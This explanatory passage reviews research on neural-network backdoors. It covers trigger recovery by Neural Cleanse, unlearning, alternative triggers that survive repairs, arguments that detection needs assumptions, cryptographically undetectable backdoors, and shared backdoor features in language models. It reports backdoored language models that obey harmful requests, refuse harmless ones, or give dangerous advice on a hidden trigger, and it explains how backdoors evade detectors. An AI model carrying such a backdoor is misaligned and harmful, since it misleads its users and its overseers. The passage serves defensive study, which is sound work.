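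Now suppose that the trigger is a single pixel, that the class mean is spread equally over 100 other pixels, and that the defender measures the size of a change by adding up its absolute values, much as Neural Cleanse adds up its mask. The trigger pixel has a weight of 0.142 in the model, and each of the others has 0.042. The smallest change that works uses the trigger pixel alone and has a size of 2.9, compared with 10 in a model without a backdoor. This time the defender recovers the planted trigger exactly. By measuring size this way, the defender assumes that the trigger is concentrated in a few places, which is reasonable for stickers but not for noise.

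Models backdoored with LIRA passed the Neural Cleanse test on all four datasets, and on two of them they looked less suspicious than the clean model. A likely reason is that Neural Cleanse searches for one mask and one pattern that work on all images, while LIRA's noise differs from image to image. Neural Cleanse also relies on most labels having no backdoor. An attack that shifts triggered inputs from every class to the next one breaks this assumption, and it doesn't send them all to a single label.

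### Unlearning the recovered trigger

A defender who has recovered a trigger can use it to repair the model. Wang, Yao and colleagues propose filtering out inputs that activate the same neurons as the recovered trigger, pruning those neurons, or unlearning. In unlearning, the defender adds the recovered trigger T̂ to ordinary inputs, keeps their correct labels, and trains the model further:

minimise over θ: E[ ℓ( f_θ(x), y ) ] + w · E[ ℓ( f_θ(T̂(x)), y ) ]

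This is the joint loss again, with a weight w on the second term and the correct label y in place of η(y). If the model gives a stop sign with the sticker a probability of 0.80 for "speed limit", the gradient for that score is 0.80, so each training step lowers the score until the sticker no longer affects the prediction. The repair helps someone who has a little clean data but not enough to train a replacement model. Like J, however, the formula constrains the model only on ordinary inputs and inputs with one particular trigger.

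### Other triggers for the same backdoor

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) tested whether other inputs can activate a backdoor after a defender has neutralised the trigger used in training. They planted backdoors in ResNet-18 and VGG-19 networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They poisoned 5% or 10% of the training images with one of four triggers: a white patch, a faint blended picture, a slight warping, or a pattern generated for each image.

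For each model, they averaged the features computed just before the final classification, once for clean images and once for the same images with the trigger. They call the difference between the two averages the backdoor direction. For each image, they then searched for a small pixel change that made the target label likely and moved the features in that direction. In the ResNet-18 model with the white patch on CIFAR-10, the original trigger succeeded on 97.30% of images and these alternative triggers on 99.78%.

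The researchers then applied two repair methods to the CIFAR-10 models. BAN fine-tunes a model while disturbing its neurons, and NAD fine-tunes it to imitate a clean model's internal attention. The table gives attack success on ResNet-18, where chance is about 10%:

| Trained trigger | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative triggers after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative triggers after NAD |
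|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patch | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Warping | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Blended picture | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Generated pattern | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that alternative triggers still succeed more than 90% of the time after defences, but the figures for these two methods range from 63% to 87%. They also tried unlearning with the original trigger and correct labels, which reduced the original trigger's success to near chance, except for the generated patterns. The alternative triggers often remained highly effective.

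Other triggers are unsurprising because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which the networks reduce to 512 features. If the reduction were linear, the image could change in at least 2,560 independent directions without affecting the features. A real network isn't linear, but many different images can still produce nearly the same features, and J fixes the output for only a small fraction of these images.

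Showing that the alternative triggers use the planted backdoor is harder. An ordinary targeted attack, which searches only for the target label without using the backdoor direction, succeeded on 99.89% of images in the same white-patch model. Targeted attacks often succeed on clean models too. Abad and colleagues checked that the original triggers don't work on clean models, but they don't report the same image-by-image search on those models. Without that comparison, a success rate of 80% after a repair could reflect a surviving backdoor, the model's general vulnerability to targeted attacks, or both. The alternative triggers do move the features further along the backdoor direction than the ordinary attack does, but the search explicitly optimizes for that movement.

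Abad and colleagues got better evidence by directly moving the features of clean images along the direction. The average probability of the target label rose from about 7% to about 90% at 0.6 of the distance the trigger usually moves them, and to nearly 100% at the full distance. This shows that the direction leads to the target label. The evidence would be stronger if they had compared it with a direction that leads to the same label in a model without a backdoor.

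Untargeted attacks rarely produced the backdoor's target label. In the CIFAR-10 model with the warping trigger, they did so only 1.03% of the time. A defender therefore can't conclude that a label is safe just because untargeted attacks rarely produce it.

Abad and colleagues also tried unlearning the alternative triggers. After this retraining, those triggers still succeeded 97.70% of the time on the white-patch ResNet-18 model, and newly found ones succeeded 97.24% of the time. They argue that removing one trigger leaves the wider region of features open to others. But the retraining hadn't removed the model's response to the triggers it used, so the experiment can't show what would remain after a successful removal.

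Abad and colleagues propose removing the model's response to the whole region of features, instead of to one pattern of pixels, but they don't test a new defence that does this. BAN already works on the network's internal behaviour, so a defence needs more than a move from pixels to features. The threat is also limited in practice, because they had to optimise each alternative trigger for one image and one model, whereas anyone can put a sticker on a sign. They leave finding a single alternative trigger that works on many images to future work.

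### Why a defender needs assumptions

Abad and colleagues suggest that their results make detection easier, because a defender can look for any change that activates the backdoor, even if it isn't the original trigger. But some changes also make clean models give nearly every input the same label, so the defender still has to decide which changes indicate a backdoor. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that nobody can make this kind of distinction without assumptions. Their claim has three premises and concerns poisoned examples in a training set, not finished models.

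- The defender sees the examples and their labels but not how they came about.
- An honest process could have produced the same dataset as the attacker, as in the earlier example of cats wearing hats.
- A detection method that receives the same data gives the same verdict.

So the method must be wrong about either the attacked dataset or the honest one. The last premise is hard to dispute, since even a method that uses random numbers would give each verdict with the same probability in both cases. The first premise no longer holds if the developer keeps records of where the data came from, just as a trusted copy of the original weights can expose a later edit.

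The second premise is the most open to objection, because nobody expects honest data to contain hundreds of stop signs with yellow squares and the label "speed limit". But a defender who rejects such data relies on knowledge of what honest data look like, which is the kind of assumption that Khaddaj and colleagues say is unavoidable. A defender can therefore catch many real backdoors without contradicting the argument, which rules out only a method that works for any data and any trigger.

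Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume, and describe how each assumption can fail:

| Assumption | What can break it |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples look different inside the network | An attack designed to remove the difference |
| The trigger is small or has a known form | A natural-looking object such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean ones | Some clean-label attacks |
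| Useful features occur in more examples than an attacker can poison | Features that are rare but important |

They instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure a feature's strength by how much one more training example with the feature improves a model's average performance on examples that have it. If g(k) is that average when exactly k training examples have the feature, its strength is g(k+1) − g(k). An effective backdoor has a low g(0) and a high g(p), where p is the number of poisoned examples. If g rises by 10 units over 500 examples, for instance, at least one of those examples must add 0.02 or more.

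This assumption is useful because it depends on the attack's success. If some natural feature were stronger than the trigger, an attacker could use that feature instead, and a defence would have no reason to remove the planted feature rather than the natural one. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore look for the feature that gives an attacker the most influence, instead of trying to work out who put a feature there.

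To apply the idea, they trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and estimated how each training example affected the result on every other. Poisoned examples should strongly support one another. If the assumption holds and the estimates are accurate enough, the group with the most mutual support is exactly the poisoned set. Finding that group exactly is too slow, so they used an approximate search, removed the 10% of examples with the highest scores (20% in one case), and retrained.

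They tested the defence against eight attacks. It raised accuracy on triggered images, measured against their correct labels, from between 10.7% and 75.6% to between 83.1% and 85.1%, and lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An earlier defence, which relies on poisoned examples not helping clean accuracy, did better on six of the attacks. On the other two, both clean-label attacks, it left accuracy on triggered images at 82.3% and 71.3%, which fits the weakness in the table.

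One experiment shows how the strongest-feature assumption can fail. With 5% of the data poisoned, a random half of CIFAR-10 contains about 1,250 poisoned images. In one attack, the backdoor worked so well with that many that adding another made no difference, so its measured strength was almost zero. The estimated strengths then ranked a poisoned example above a clean one only 60.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained on 30% of the data, which contains about 750 poisoned images, the figure rose to 99.3%. They diagnosed the problem by looking at how models responded to the poisoned images, but a real defender wouldn't know which images were poisoned.

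### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Khaddaj and colleagues describe a defender who lacks information. Under cryptographic undetectability, the defender has all the model's parameters but cannot feasibly compute from them whether the model has a backdoor.

The definition uses a guessing game in which a fair coin toss decides whether the defender gets a clean model or a backdoored one. If the defender guesses correctly with probability p, their advantage is |2p − 1|, which is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for certainty. The backdoor is undetectable if the advantage of every efficient algorithm shrinks towards zero as the network gets wider. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

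In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues gave the first proofs that a backdoor can be undetectable. One proof applies to defenders who can only query the model. Another applies to defenders who can read every parameter, but only for networks with a single layer of random weights. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues extend this stronger guarantee to pre-trained image classifiers with several layers.

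The extension needs a clean model for comparison, and nobody can write down the distribution of weights that honest training produces. Choudhary and colleagues therefore use copies of the original model with a little random noise added to some weights. They prove that, under certain conditions, this noise changes none of the model's labels, so any sound detector has to classify the noisy copies as clean. Distinguishing these copies from the backdoored models is at least as hard as a statistical problem that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve, though, as is usual in cryptography, this belief is unproven.

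In tests, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on CIFAR-10. Neural Cleanse and two other detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 across nine combinations of network and dataset, equivalent to guessing correctly 56% of the time. The backdoored models were also 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals on clean data, which is a problem for the guarantee. If the noise causes this drop, the noisy copies don't behave like the original, and if the backdoor causes it, a defender can gain an advantage by measuring accuracy. The proof describes what happens as networks grow, so it doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is undetectable at the sizes tested.

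The theorem also applies only to an attacker who can set the weights directly. A data-only attacker can't choose the weights with the precision the proof requires, so the theorem gives no reason to think that ordinary poisoning is undetectable. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that researchers should put more effort into removing backdoors without first detecting them. The most obvious way is to fine-tune every model, but in their experiments fine-tuning weakened the attack only in some cases.

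### Shared structure in language models

Backdoors that nobody has tried to hide may have much in common. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for features shared by backdoors in six language models: Qwen3 8B, 14B and 32B, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, and Llama 3.1 8B. The backdoored behaviors included obeying harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, misjudging the sentiment of a text and giving dangerous advice to users in a particular country.

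They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that translate a model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and its backdoored version and noted which features changed most. In the smallest Qwen3 model, five features ranked in the top ten for at least two of the three backdoors used in the search.

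To test whether these features mattered, Mahmoud and colleagues suppressed them on triggered prompts and amplified them on ordinary ones. Suppressing one feature cut the success of a sentiment backdoor by 96% and of the country backdoor by 79%, although they had used neither backdoor to choose the features. Amplifying another produced the sentiment backdoor's behaviour on 89% of ordinary prompts. But no single feature controlled every backdoor. The weakest results were for a sentiment backdoor planted by editing the weights, where the best feature reduced attack success by only 42%.

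They then trained a classifier to recognise triggered prompts from the ten features that changed most in one backdoor, and applied it unchanged to the others. The scores below give the chance that a method ranks a triggered prompt above a clean one, so 0.5 is guessing:

| Model | Classifier | Best single feature | Best method without these features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.784 | 0.822 | 0.651 |
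| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.677 | 0.780 | 0.633 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.662 | 0.797 | 0.698 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.740 | 0.697 | 0.655 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.807 | 0.868 | 0.739 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.601 | 0.813 | 0.591 |

The classifier beat the alternatives on five of the six models, though only narrowly on Llama. The best single feature scored higher than the classifier on every model except the smaller Gemma, but a defender would have to know which feature to use. If that feature was chosen using these same tests, a defender facing an unknown backdoor would probably do worse. Even the classifier's highest score, 0.807, is modest for a filter. If the scores for clean and triggered prompts followed bell curves of equal width, a filter that wrongly flagged 1% of clean prompts would catch only about 14% of triggered ones.

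The method detects triggered prompts, not backdoored models, so it can flag a backdoor only when a trigger arrives. To find the features, the defender also needs a clean model and a backdoored version of it, which they could make by planting a known backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the shared features aren't universal and that they haven't tested attackers who adapt to the detector.

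These findings are consistent with the cryptographic results. Choudhary and colleagues designed their attack so that its traces would look like noise. But most of the language-model backdoors came from ordinary fine-tuning, and the joint loss doesn't reward hiding internal changes. In the terms of Khaddaj and colleagues, shared features are another assumption about the attack, one that experiments support for several common methods.

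A defender who does the fine-tuning can use this assumption without detecting anything. Mahmoud and colleagues blocked the shared features while training on poisoned data. In the smallest Qwen3 model, this cut the success rate of the harmful-request backdoor from 95.00% to 3.03%, and that of the country backdoor from 89.00% to 2.02%. The protection was less reliable elsewhere. In the smaller Gemma model, the country backdoor still succeeded 29.20% of the time, compared with 32.32% without the defence. Refusal backdoors were also harder to prevent, probably because they share features with the refusals that a safe model needs.
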